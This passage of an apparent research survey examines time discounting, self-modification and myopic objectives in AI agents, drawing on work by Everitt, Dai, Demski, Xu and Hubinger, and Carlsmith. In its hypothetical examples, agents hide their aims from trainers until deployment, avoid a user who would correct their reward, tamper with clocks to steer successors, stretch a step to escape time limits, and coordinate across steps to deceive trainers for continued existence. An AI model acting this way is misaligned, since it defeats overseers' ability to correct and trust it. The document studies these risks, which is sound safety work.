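Suppose the agent builds a successor on day 0, and the successor then faces the earlier coin-toss bet without knowing the date. The bet pays 1 on day 0 and loses 2 on day 10. As before, an agent that discounts from its present refuses the bet, while one that discounts from day 0 accepts it. The agent's present is day 0 when it builds the successor, so it gains by making the successor discount from day 0 too.

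The builder would do even better if the successor had a reliable calendar. The successor would then accept the bet on day 0 and refuse it on day 10, which is worth 0.5 to the builder. It could also keep discounting from its own present, because the builder would gain nothing by changing that. Accurate clocks can therefore help an agent plan and also protect its objective from being rewritten.

A builder has a similar reason to intervene if its successor will run as two copies that share a choice. In the earlier example, where a program starts on day 0 and again on day 10, counting from each copy's own start favours the late copy's reward of 2. A builder on day 0 prefers the early copy's reward of 1 and would give up to 0.27 to fix the origin at day 0. If the successor might be able to send rewards into the past, the builder would also want it to care about the past, but a successor that counts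 only from its own present does not.

Even when the date is certain, copying γ may not preserve the preference. Suppose an agent takes one step a day and discounts by 0.9 per day, while its successor will take ten steps a day and apply γ at every step. If the successor inherits a γ of 0.9, it will discount by about 0.35 per day. To preserve its own degree of patience, the agent has to set the successor's γ to about 0.99. An engineer who compared the two values might wrongly conclude that the agent had made its successor more patient.

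### Judging the future by present or future values

In all these cases, the agent judges its successor's choices by its own present weights. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much this matters by comparing three agents that can change their own goals or behaviour at any step.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment using the utility function it will have at that moment. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to the maximum. Everitt and colleagues prove that making this change is optimal for a hedonistic agent, which afterwards has no reason to play good chess and might care only about surviving.

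An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if self-modification had no effect on them. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, because a successor with different goals would be worse at achieving the agent's present goals.

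All three discount exponentially, with a γ that they can't rewrite, so applying these results to the discount itself is an inference. An agent with γ = 0.9 values a reward of 1 every day forever at 10. With γ = 0.999 it would value the same rewards at 1,000, so a hedonistic agent would raise γ as far as it could. An agent that judges by its present γ gains nothing from the higher value, and may lose by raising γ. Suppose its successor will choose tomorrow between 100 at once and 105 a day later. Today's agent values these at 90 and about 85, but a successor with γ = 0.99 would wait for the 105.

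The hyperbolic agent's choice on Monday depends on the same distinctions:

| Agent | How it judges the future on Monday | What it does on Monday | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the weights it will have later | Sets all its weights to 1 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Ignorant | By Monday's weights, expecting to keep to its plan | Leaves its weights alone | 16 on Tuesday |
| Realistic | By Monday's weights, expecting to change its mind | Fixes its weights to dates | 30 on Wednesday |

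A realistic agent modifies itself if it has hyperbolic weights and a moving present. The same code would rank future plans differently later, so to preserve its current ranking, the agent has to change the code to remove "now" from its goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that realistic agents are essentially non-modifying, but under their assumptions, an agent that leaves its code alone also keeps its ranking.

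In their later work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe a design without this motive. In their example, an agent in a small grid world is mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks. If it passes the user, the user will correct its reward function to reward diamonds instead. An agent that foresees how the correction will change its behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

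By the same reasoning, a hyperbolic agent with the second design would have no reason to fix its weights. It would keep discounting from the present and abandoning its plans. Designers who want a non-exponential preference about "now" to last may have to accept that inconsistency.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

Real agents make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee for realistic agents then fails. Suppose an agent's choices can fall short of the best available by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the value it loses from then on can be as large as

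ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01, the possible loss reaches the maximum after about 67 steps if γ = 0.9 and about 920 if γ = 0.99. At launch, an agent with γ = 0.9 gives so little weight to rewards from step 67 onward that it rates a successor that wastes all of them almost as highly as a perfect one. Heavy discounting therefore gives an agent little reason to protect the goals of its later versions, including the discount itself.

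These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every such agent will deteriorate this far. They also find that the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the maximum loss for an agent that optimises perfectly but has the wrong discount factor. An engineer's mistake in setting γ is therefore less dangerous in this respect than an agent's mistakes in choosing its successor.

### Other ways to control a later self

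An agent may have reasons to leave its weights alone. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that its creators might have blocked such changes, or that it might dislike changing itself. It might also hide its ability to change itself until people could no longer stop it. If it were racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, even a delay of a few nanoseconds for the rewrite might be too long.

When the reward is money, financial markets can make the rewrite unnecessary. Miller and Yampolskiy note that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. In their example, the Tuesday self could agree to wait for the 30 and borrow against it. At any interest rate below 87.5 per cent a day, it would have more than 16 to spend on Tuesday.

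An agent that can't change or bind its successor can still plan around it. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's later selves as opponents in a game. In one example, the agent's weights on the next three steps are 2, 1 and 2, but at the second step its weights on the last two will be 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 now and nothing afterwards, which is worth 8. Alternatively, it can take 1 now and let its next self choose between two continuations:

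| Rewards over the three steps | Value to today's self | Value of the last two steps to the next self |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Today's self prefers the second row, but its next self will choose the first, so today's self does best to take the 4. Being able to fix the next self's weights would be worth 1 to today's self.

This approach also stops the constant-horizon agent described earlier from waiting forever. If it looks two steps ahead and predicts its later selves correctly, it can settle on collecting the reward at either odd or even steps. Both patterns are stable, and Lattimore and Hutter see the lack of a single answer as another reason to prefer time-consistent discounts.

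Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an agent might make its successor less intelligent, or corrupt its information, so that the successor defers to the original plan. In the Monday example, a false date could be enough, although they don't discuss this. If the Tuesday self thinks it is still Monday, it values the dated rewards at 8 and 10 and chooses the 30. An agent could therefore tamper with a clock to control its successor's choices, as well as to make a delay count for less.

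The successor might respond by changing how much time passes for it. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that the rewritten formula needs a measure of elapsed time, and that there is no single measure under relativity. A later self that is only partly bound could travel close to the speed of light to affect its own preferences. A clone that made such a trip might also return with different preferences. Suppose m counts years, and a clone returns from a trip that took 10 years at home and 6 on board. If both agents can have 100 now or 112 in a year, the agent that stayed home waits for the 112, while the clone takes the 100. Counting m by a shared calendar would remove the disagreement.

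### Objectives with no place for "now"

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) describes an agent that never needs to bind its later selves in this way. Before observing anything, the agent chooses the best policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation, and then follows it without re-evaluating it as it learns more. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. A UDT agent pays after tails, even though it then gains nothing by paying, because before the toss that policy is worth $4,950 on average. The theory's utility function assigns a value to a whole world history, without Lewis's mark for the agent's position. A fixed-date objective fits this form because the history contains every date and reward the formula needs, but a moving-present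 objective doesn't fit because it also needs the value of s, which no history contains.

Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, argues that indexical values are not consistent under reflection, meaning that an agent with such values would choose to replace them. UDT avoids the problem by leaving these values out, but people seem to have them, and Dai considers it an open question what to do about this.

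The discussion of an earlier essay by Dai, *Where do selfish values come from?*, illustrates the point with "I" instead of "now". Someone is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, a selfish person prefers the 2, because both copies are future selves. But the copy that chooses will be just as selfish, so it will take the 1. The person therefore has a reason to become less selfish before the copying, much as the hyperbolic agent has a reason to rewrite itself on Monday.

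Dai considers three responses: people could freeze their present values, rewind them to what they were before experience changed them, or keep them and accept the inconsistency. For a time index, freezing would fix the origin at today, and rewinding might move it back to launch. Dai expects an AI to freeze its values, because it would judge the options by the values it has at the time. A person might instead see the earlier changes as mistakes to undo. Dai doesn't conclude which response is right.

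The agent that discounts exponentially and has a reliable calendar has no reason to rewrite its preference about the present, so it is an exception to Dai's general claim. The exception is narrow, because this agent's preference leads to the same choices as a preference about dates.

For AI safety, it matters whether an agent keeps a property as well as whether it starts with it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski says that properties that persist "tile", and argues that an AI must have no motive to remove its safeguards, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. Short-sightedness based on hyperbolic weights does not tile in a realistic agent that can rewrite itself.

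A commenter on Dai's 2023 essay, who works on infra-Bayesian physicalism, likens selfishness among copies to hyperbolic discounting. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree, either as copies that exist at the same time or as selves at different times. The commenter accepts that people may really have such values, but thinks rational agents should settle the disagreement through internal negotiation and become coherent. Dai replies that most of the problems in the essay are still wide open.

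### Whether later selves have to agree

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that an agent needs to resolve disagreements with its future self. In the discussion of Dai's essay *Reflections on prerationality*, he argues that a change in the person alone can justify a change in values, which are partly about that person, but not in beliefs, which are about the world. Two people can want different things without either being irrational, and Hanson thinks the same is true of one person at two times. He calls such conflicts "unfortunate, but hardly irrational". Miller and Yampolskiy agree that an agent can be rational in the economist's sense, with complete and transitive preferences that it acts on, and still disagree with its future self.

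Hanson's comparison with two people works best when little connects a person's earlier and later selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* allows that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone who has changed so much that no large concerns last. It finds the puzzle in people who have lasting concerns but make choices that serve those concerns badly.

A commenter replying to Hanson argues that if people could easily bind their future selves, and had no direct objection to doing so, it would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Hanson answers that a slave owner would also want slaves to share the owner's preferences, and asks whether people should treat their future selves as slaves. Another commenter objects that the same argument would rule out keeping future selves from dying of neglect, which people clearly should do, because a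 slave owner would want that for slaves too. This commenter thinks a friend is a better comparison, since someone might decline to change a friend's preferences even if it were easy. But a friend already has preferences that the change would violate, while a future self does not yet exist.

The value of the rewrite also depends on which weights are used. It is worth 2 by Monday's weights, but by Tuesday's it causes a loss of 1. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* finds a similar problem with the advice to put up with pain now because we will be compensated later. The advice counts all of a person's selves equally, but someone who cares more about the near future denies that they should count equally.

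The discussion of Dai's essay also raises the possibility of a compromise that leaves both selves better off. The Monday example allows one, although the numbers here are an inference. On Monday, the agent sets aside 1.5 that its Tuesday self will receive on Tuesday if that self agrees to wait. On Tuesday, waiting is then worth 16.5, compared with 16 for not waiting. On Monday, the deal is worth 9.25 after accounting for the payment, compared with 8 for doing nothing. But a rewrite that required no payment would be worth 10, so an agent that gave no weight to its Tuesday self's point of view would still prefer the rewrite.

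Some preferences about the present survive because they rarely affect a choice. In an example from Derek Parfit, a patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or is due to have a one-hour operation later today. Most people would rather learn that the long operation was over, although a week earlier they would have chosen the short one. No fixed set of weights on dates would produce this change. Dougherty, in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, uses a similar case to show that people care more about their future than their past. But Parfit's patient can't choose which operation he gets, so his earlier self usually has nothing to gain by removing the preference.

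In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends a view close to Hanson's, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea that each moment's self is a separate decision-maker. On this view, the Tuesday self has no duty to carry out Monday's plan, because it is choosing only Tuesday's action. The Monday self may still bind the Tuesday self, and ought to if it can. DiGiovanni stresses that intending to wait does not bind later selves, just as announcing a rule does not oblige other people to follow it.

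The dispute is therefore about what the Tuesday self should do if it is free to choose. Both sides accept that the Monday self may have good reason to bind the Tuesday self if it can. Whether a hyperbolic agent keeps its preference about "now" depends more on whether it plans around its own changes of mind and can modify its own code than on whether the preference is rational.

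## Myopic objectives

The agents in the previous section disagree with their later selves because they care about later moments. A myopic agent doesn't care about later moments at all. Its discount factor, γ, is 0, so the current step has a weight of 1 and every later step has a weight of 0. Slowing the clock gains the agent nothing, because the effective discount factor, γᶜ, stays at 0 for any clock speed c above 0. Only stopping the clock completely helps, because a later reward then appears to have no delay. The time index therefore only has to fix where the present step ends.

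### The safety hope

Suppose an AI in training can either earn a reward of 1 now by doing something its trainers will notice and correct, or hide its aims, earn nothing now and collect 100 after deployment, 20 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, hiding is worth about 12, so the AI hides its aims. With γ = 0, hiding is worth nothing, so the AI takes the immediate reward and the trainers see the problem.

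*Open Problems with Myopia* treats deception the same way, as giving up reward now for more reward later. Its standard example of a myopic agent imitates a human one step at a time. A far-sighted imitator might give someone an oversimplified plan today, because a person following a simple plan will be easier to imitate tomorrow. A myopic imitator has no reason to do this, but it could still be dangerous through incompetence. If it saw someone buy paperclips, it might wrongly conclude that humans want as many as possible, and try to turn the universe into paperclips.

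### Three definitions and one button

In the basic version of Xu and Hubinger's button game, pressing the button gives an agent a reward of 1 now and takes 10 from the agent at the next step. If every agent presses, each one after the first ends up with −9, whereas each would get 0 if none pressed. Xu and Hubinger want agents that press, as they do in the version with a penalty after step 1,000.

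They call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero, meaning γ = 0. Such an agent would apparently press. An exponential discounter values pressing at 1 − 10γ, so any agent with γ below 0.1 would press too. The game therefore can't be used to distinguish an agent that ignores the future from one that cares about it slightly.

In *Partial Agency*, Demski proposes the broader idea of a partial agent, which uses some of the ways it could influence its score and ignores others. In game theory, for example, a player's strategy affects the result directly, but also indirectly if the other players know it and respond to it. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution, each player optimises only the direct effect.

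The button game has the same structure. Let x be 1 if the agent presses and 0 if it refrains, and let y be 1 if the previous agent pressed and 0 if it didn't. The agent's reward is

x − 10y

A partial agent treats y as fixed, so it presses and gains 1. If both agents reason identically, y always equals x, and the reward becomes −9x. An agent that takes this into account doesn't press. Both kinds of agent care only about the current step, so a discount factor of 0 doesn't determine which kind a designer will get.

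Demski's idea of partial agency is not only about time. It also includes agents that change their beliefs to fit the world without changing the world to fit their beliefs, and agents that leave their off switch alone. He admits that the concept is crude and that it might be odd to call a myopic agent partial when it simply has an unusual time preference.

Demski has also described myopia as refusing certain Pareto improvements, which here are changes that raise the reward at some step without lowering it at any other. An agent that accepts every such improvement behaves as if it had one fixed set of weights on the rewards at different steps.

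Under this definition, universal pressing in the button game is surprisingly not myopic, although this is an inference. If every agent presses, the earliest agent to switch to refraining would lose 1, because no predecessor's switch spares it a penalty. The agents therefore refuse no Pareto improvement by pressing, which is also what a consistent agent with γ = 0.05 would choose. If the last agent's button penalised the first agent, everyone would gain 9 if all refrained, and pressing would count as myopic.

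The constant-horizon agent described earlier, which waits forever for a growing reward, fits this definition better. It gets nothing at any step, so collecting the reward at any point would improve one step and harm none. Demski finds the definition unsatisfying because it describes what a myopic agent refuses to do but not what it is trying to do.

### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

Xu and Hubinger use "myopia" to mean a way of reasoning, not a way of training. Myopic training scores each action separately, without counting later rewards. They say such training might produce an agent that reasons myopically but doesn't guarantee it, and that it is unclear exactly what myopic reasoning is.

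One difficulty is that a useful score usually has to reflect long-term value. Suppose a person scores each change an AI makes to a company's software by guessing how many customers the change will attract over the next year. The AI can earn high scores by making the same forecast, so training rewards it for thinking a year ahead even though every score arrives immediately.

The algebra shows how little the timing of the score reveals. Let M(s, a) be the score for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. For any γ below 1, define a new reward

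R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A far-sighted agent that maximises the discounted sum of R will value each action at exactly M(s, a), so it will choose the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises M. For example, if γ = 0.9, the action's score is 9 and the best score in the next state is 10, then R is 0. To the far-sighted agent, the action's whole value comes from what happens next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately combine short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, as the next section discusses.

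Demski describes how some kinds of training can discourage long-term strategies. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. In ordinary supervised learning, where the network learns from correct answers, training credits the second answer only to the parts of the network that produced it. It penalizes the parts that worsened the first answer without crediting them for the second, so the trick tends to disappear. Reinforcement learning can preserve such tricks because it explicitly tracks benefits across time. Demski adds that even a network trained on one question at a time could contain a reasoner with longer-term aims that gives short-sighted answers during training.

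Proving that an agent reasons myopically wouldn't prove that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent that cares only about the current step could still have the goal of not pressing the button. Every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. They are more concerned about an agent whose immediate goal is to do well in training, since this would make it look safe. But they think such a goal is more complicated than most training objectives and unlikely to arise.

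### Deals between steps

An agent that cares only about its current reward can still refrain from pressing, because its choice is evidence about what the previous agent did. If all the agents reason alike and this one presses, the previous one probably pressed too, so this one gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the previous one probably refrained too, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks better by 9, even counting only current reward. Xu and Hubinger call this superrationality, which means cooperating because similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion.

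The agents needn't be identical, since even a modest similarity in their reasoning is enough to make this one refrain. Let q be the probability that the previous agent pressed if this one presses, minus the probability that it pressed if this one refrains. Pressing then appears to change the current reward by 1 − 10q, so the agent refrains whenever q is above 0.1.

A reliable step counter could undermine the deal, although this is also an inference. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses. The second knows this, so it learns nothing new about the first from its own choice, and it presses too. The same reasoning applies to every later agent. The deal survives more easily if agents don't know their step number, or if they follow a policy they would have chosen before learning it. An accurate counter, suggested in an earlier section as a remedy for the button with a penalty after step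 1,000, would also help here, but for a different reason.

In the case of deception, Xu and Hubinger suggest that the agents might gain continued existence from the deal, because the next training update might drastically change an agent that fails to deceive its trainers. The agents might also gain deployment, which is unlikely for any one agent but could be extremely valuable.

They also describe a game with two buttons. STOP ends the game and gives the agent 1, while DEFERENCE gives the agent −1 and the previous agent 10. An agent that knows it exists might as well press STOP. But if the previous agent could be simulating this agent to decide whether to let it exist, the agent might press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of existing. It would then serve an earlier agent's interests even though it cares only about its own.

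### Whether training removes the deals

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* replies that common reinforcement learning methods train agents to break such deals. By the time an agent chooses, the previous agent has already pressed or refrained, so pressing scores 1 more than refraining either way. Training therefore reinforces pressing.

The 2026 paper *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* supports this reply. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model, on games against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both betrayed, while a lone betrayer got 2 and the copy it betrayed got −1. For each game, the researchers sampled 16 responses and scored each by its average result against the other 15. If eight cooperated, the cooperators would average about −0.07 and the betrayers about 1.07, so training favoured betrayal even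 though all 16 would have scored 1 if they had all cooperated.

The training also changed Kimi's opinions about decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends betraying a copy because it evaluates an action by what it causes, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because it evaluates an action by what it is evidence for. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On a set of 130 questions, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential theory to the causal one, and two moved the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a copy was irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

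The researchers designed the games to produce this effect efficiently, and they think AI companies are very unlikely to train models on anything so similar. They also say that other training might easily reverse it. Some current models start with the opposite view. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 attempts when asked which theory they preferred. That theory treats identical copies as making a single choice, so it recommends refraining in a button game between copies. A model's stated theory doesn't necessarily determine its behaviour, but designers can't assume that models will ignore such deals by default.

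Training can also favour the deals if it selects whole agents instead of individual actions. Suppose engineers run many agents through the button game and regularly replace the lowest scorers with copies of the highest. Agents that always press average close to −9 and agents that always refrain average 0, so the agents that refrain become more common. Ordinary training may fail to remove a deal that raises the training score, as successful deception might. It also has no effect on an agent that is no longer being trained.

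### A decision theory that ignores other agents

Another approach is to give the agent a decision theory that rejects such deals, which Xu and Hubinger call "dumb decision theory". An agent using it would betray copies of itself, break any bargain with other steps, and never turn itself into an agent that behaves differently. Causal decision theory meets most of these requirements but fails the last, because it does worse than its rivals on many problems and so gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself. One commenter felt a sense of doom about controlling highly capable AIs by keeping them dumb in certain ways. The reply was that such an agent might not be dumb by its own standards, and might think that agents who make these deals are wasting reward.

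Shimi and Hubinger develop a more specific proposal, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The agent has a diagram of causes and effects in which every agent's decisions are labelled. Before choosing, it finds each path from its own decision to another decision and cuts the last link. It then acts as if it can't influence any other decision, including its own later ones, and assigns those decisions probabilities that don't depend on what it does now.

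In one of their test problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the run. Cooperating in training earns nothing but lets the agent continue to deployment, where defecting earns 4. With one decision in each setting, an agent that always defects earns 1. An agent that defects with probability 5/8 earns about 1.56 on average, because it sometimes gets through training and then defects in deployment. The LCDT agent always defects. It believes its choice can't affect the overseer in training, so it has no preference there, but it expects to gain from defecting in deployment. Since it can't tell the two apart, it also defects in training, where its designers can catch it.

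This severely limits what the agent can do. It sees no point in asking a person to open a door, because it believes that nothing it does will affect the person's decision. Shimi and Hubinger suggest using LCDT mainly to simulate other reasoners, such as an idealised person who can consult copies of themselves. The protection against deception also depends on correct labels. If the agent's model represents a human as a collection of parts, none labelled as an agent, LCDT won't stop the agent from deceiving that human.

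Commenters found several further problems, including that the agent can hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose you are flying a kite and the agent burns it. The agent can't let this change its prediction of what you will decide, so it might be 99 per cent sure that the kite is gone and 80 per cent sure that you are still flying it. Hubinger accepts this, because the contradiction appears only when the agent makes a decision and doesn't affect what it learns. He adds that LCDT is meant to make bad behaviour visible in training so that designers can correct it, not to make an agent good.

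In another example, the agent swaps the wires of two buttons before you press one. This changes the result without influencing your choice. Shimi replies that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer could notice it. A third commenter imagines someone running 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and rewarding them for a particular action. If the agent thinks it might be one of the copies, it may take that action.

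An LCDT agent can consider effects any distance into the future, provided they don't pass through another decision. If it expects its later self to keep building a paperclip factory, it can decide to start one now. Assuming that it would do nothing after the current step would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from planning to gather information or think a problem through. One commenter objects that this isn't really myopia, and Shimi offers "selective myopia" as an alternative name. The important difference from a time index is that LCDT depends on which events are decisions rather than on when the present ends.

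### Whether short-term aims stay short

Some critics doubt that a very capable agent would keep short-term aims. They argue that even an agent that cares only about the next minute will think of a rock as a lasting object, because this is the easiest way to predict where the rock will be in a minute. They also argue that the ability to make things happen carries over from short periods to long ones, and that most programs able to think about the distant future will end up caring about it. Defenders reply that an agent can know that a rock will exist for centuries without caring what happens then, and that many clever people are short-sighted. The critics accept that such agents are possible but consider them unnatural, because nobody knows how to separate what an AI cares about from how it thinks.

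Training could also favour long-term aims because they can be simpler. "Collect as many stamps as possible" is a simpler goal than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight", because a myopic goal has to include some kind of time index. If both goals earn the same score in training, training might select the simpler one.

Longer-term aims might also improve the training score. Suppose trainers reward an AI for collecting stamps of every colour, but it wants only blue ones. If it cares only about today, it ignores the other colours and scores badly. If it also cares about future blue stamps, it has a reason to collect every colour for now, so that training doesn't change its goal. Training could therefore make it more far-sighted without correcting what it wants.

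Demski used to assume that agents tend to become full agents in the long run, and that attempts to prevent this would fail. He now suggests that selection processes encourage partial agency by default, and that incentives for full agency are much harder to set up. His reason is that learning requires repeated attempts with feedback, and discounting separates these attempts by making distant consequences count for very little. This is a tentative argument about what training rewards, and it doesn't rule out an agent that develops longer-term aims while it reasons. The commenter who expects training to remove deals between steps also thinks that long-term values are likely to prevail when an agent reasons at length.

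The heavy discounter in the previous section has little reason to protect its own discount. A current-step agent is the extreme case, so its designers would have to keep checking that it was still myopic.

An AI may be unsafe even if its aims stay short-term. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AIs that pursue whatever training selects for, such as reward for their current actions. Redwood expects them to be easier to defend against than AIs that scheme for long-term goals, partly because different instances generally don't share a goal. But it warns that vastly superhuman versions would still pose an enormous risk of humans losing control.

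### Where a step ends

For a language model, one step could be a single token, a message, or a long run in which the model uses other programs. Shimi and Hubinger say they have no idea how to choose a time limit for a myopic agent. If the limit is too short, the agent may be useless, and if it is too long, the agent may have reason to deceive.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers an AI that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. Taking over the world in one action would be nearly impossible, and cooperation between separate actions might be difficult, although Redwood doesn't find this very reassuring. Redwood also thinks such an AI is somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because of limits on computation.

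But training may reinforce an action according to rewards that arrive much later. Companies commonly train language models with a single reward at the end of a run, which gives every action in the run the same credit. An AI that cares only about the credit for its current action then behaves just like one that cares about the whole run.

An agent might also be able to make the step longer, although none of these proposals discusses this. Suppose the company's AI agent from the opening example gives weight only to rewards that arrive before its current step ends, and the step ends when it returns an answer. The agent could start a program that spends a year preparing, and answer only when the program has finished. The benefits of the preparation would then count in full, because the whole year falls within one step, whereas they would count for nothing if the agent answered immediately. As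 with the deadlines discussed earlier, the sharp cut-off gives the agent a strong reason to do this.

Designers could instead make the agent care only about its answer, not about anything the answer causes. A longer step would then bring no extra reward. But if the score for an answer includes a forecast of its consequences, as in the software example, the agent again has a reason to think about the distant future. Designers could also end each step with a timer, but an agent that could reach the timer would then gain by slowing or stopping it.

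## The training episode as a time limit

Engineers decide how to score a large language model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a discount factor into the model's goals, so if it ends up caring only about the near future, the reason must be which consequences of its actions affected its training.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Trainers usually divide a model's experience into episodes. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. An intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that trainers choose to call an episode and score at the end. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action within which the action's consequences can affect how training updates the model.

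Suppose training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. If the model does something on 1 January that causes trouble on 1 August, the trouble can't affect any update, because the last update happened a month earlier. Training therefore can't have punished the model for ignoring anything more than six months ahead, so the incentivized episode can be at most six months long. It could be much shorter. If trainers score each task after ten minutes and nothing that happens later affects an update, the episode is ten minutes long.

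Carlsmith counts only consequences that happen before the update responds to them, which he calls causal sensitivity. This excludes scores based on forecasts, like the one for software changes in the previous section, even though a perfect forecast would produce the same update as waiting a year for the actual result. Carlsmith notes that forecasts are one way to train a model to plan far ahead using short episodes.

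The incentivized episode limits the feedback that training can use, but it doesn't limit the goals that a model can acquire. A model that trainers score after ten minutes may still learn a goal with no time limit, like the stamp collector in the previous section. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to influence what happens in a trillion years.

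The two kinds of episode can also differ in length. Trainers might call each token prediction by a language model an episode. But the model's work on one token can help it predict later ones, and ordinary training rewards it for that, so the incentivized episode is longer than a token. Selecting among models can have the same effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, engineers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep whichever does best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to prepare for the last one would have an advantage, even if the engineers called each game an episode.

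A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects to his claim that, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. Suppose trainers could read a model's internal workings very well, and rewarded it whenever they found signs that it cared about the distant future. Every reward would arrive within the episode, yet training would push the model towards a long-term goal as directly as it can push towards anything. The commenter compares this to keeping x small, which also keeps x² small, regardless of which one someone meant to control. On this view, "incentivizing episode" would be a better name, because the definition identifies which events shape the model but leaves open what they shape it to want.

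Carlsmith partly anticipates this. He accepts that a longer-term goal may earn more reward within the episode, and that it is then more natural to say training pushes the model towards that goal. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "directly". But the commenter's point still matters to anyone who uses the episode as a safety limit, because the model may have goals about what happens in August even if nothing after 1 July affected its training.

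### Cooperation between one-step episodes

To show how hard it can be to tell where an incentivized episode ends, Carlsmith imagines an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and its trainers treat each day as an episode. If training teaches it to choose the 10 for the next day's agent, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

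Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already run a similar test. Their agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice, which it can't see:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current step, but costs the agent 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so they wanted the agent to defect. Whether it did depended on the training method:

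| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Almost never learned to cooperate |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often cooperated, given large populations and frequent selection |
| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE loop around it | Cooperated only if the outer loop covered more than one step |
| Q-learning | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs |

REINFORCE is a simple method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. With a discount factor of 0, it favours defecting for the same reason that the commenter in the previous section expected training to favour pressing the button. Carlsmith understands it similarly, but he was unsure whether an unexpectedly good episode might also reinforce the habits that led to it. For an agent that chooses at random with fixed odds, this effect shouldn't matter on average, because its previous choice is independent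 of its present one and a good episode favours both actions equally.

Population-based training also selects between whole agents, replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth at regular intervals. Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons why this can produce cooperation. It may select for performance over a longer period than a single step. It may also favor cooperation through a correlation between steps, since a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated at the previous step too and so gets a higher reward. The second reason would explain why cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step. The same kind of correlation made the deals between steps in the previous section possible.

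In the ten runs that failed the test, agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent may defect several times in a row, but every defection after the first earns −0.5, which lowers the estimate again. Carlsmith calls the result somewhat surprising, but it required a special setup. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Cooperation could then persist through runs of 50,000 steps, whereas agents without this kind of start always learned to defect.

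The paper also tests a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. It also greatly reduced cooperation under population-based training, although groups of ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping didn't help in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster.

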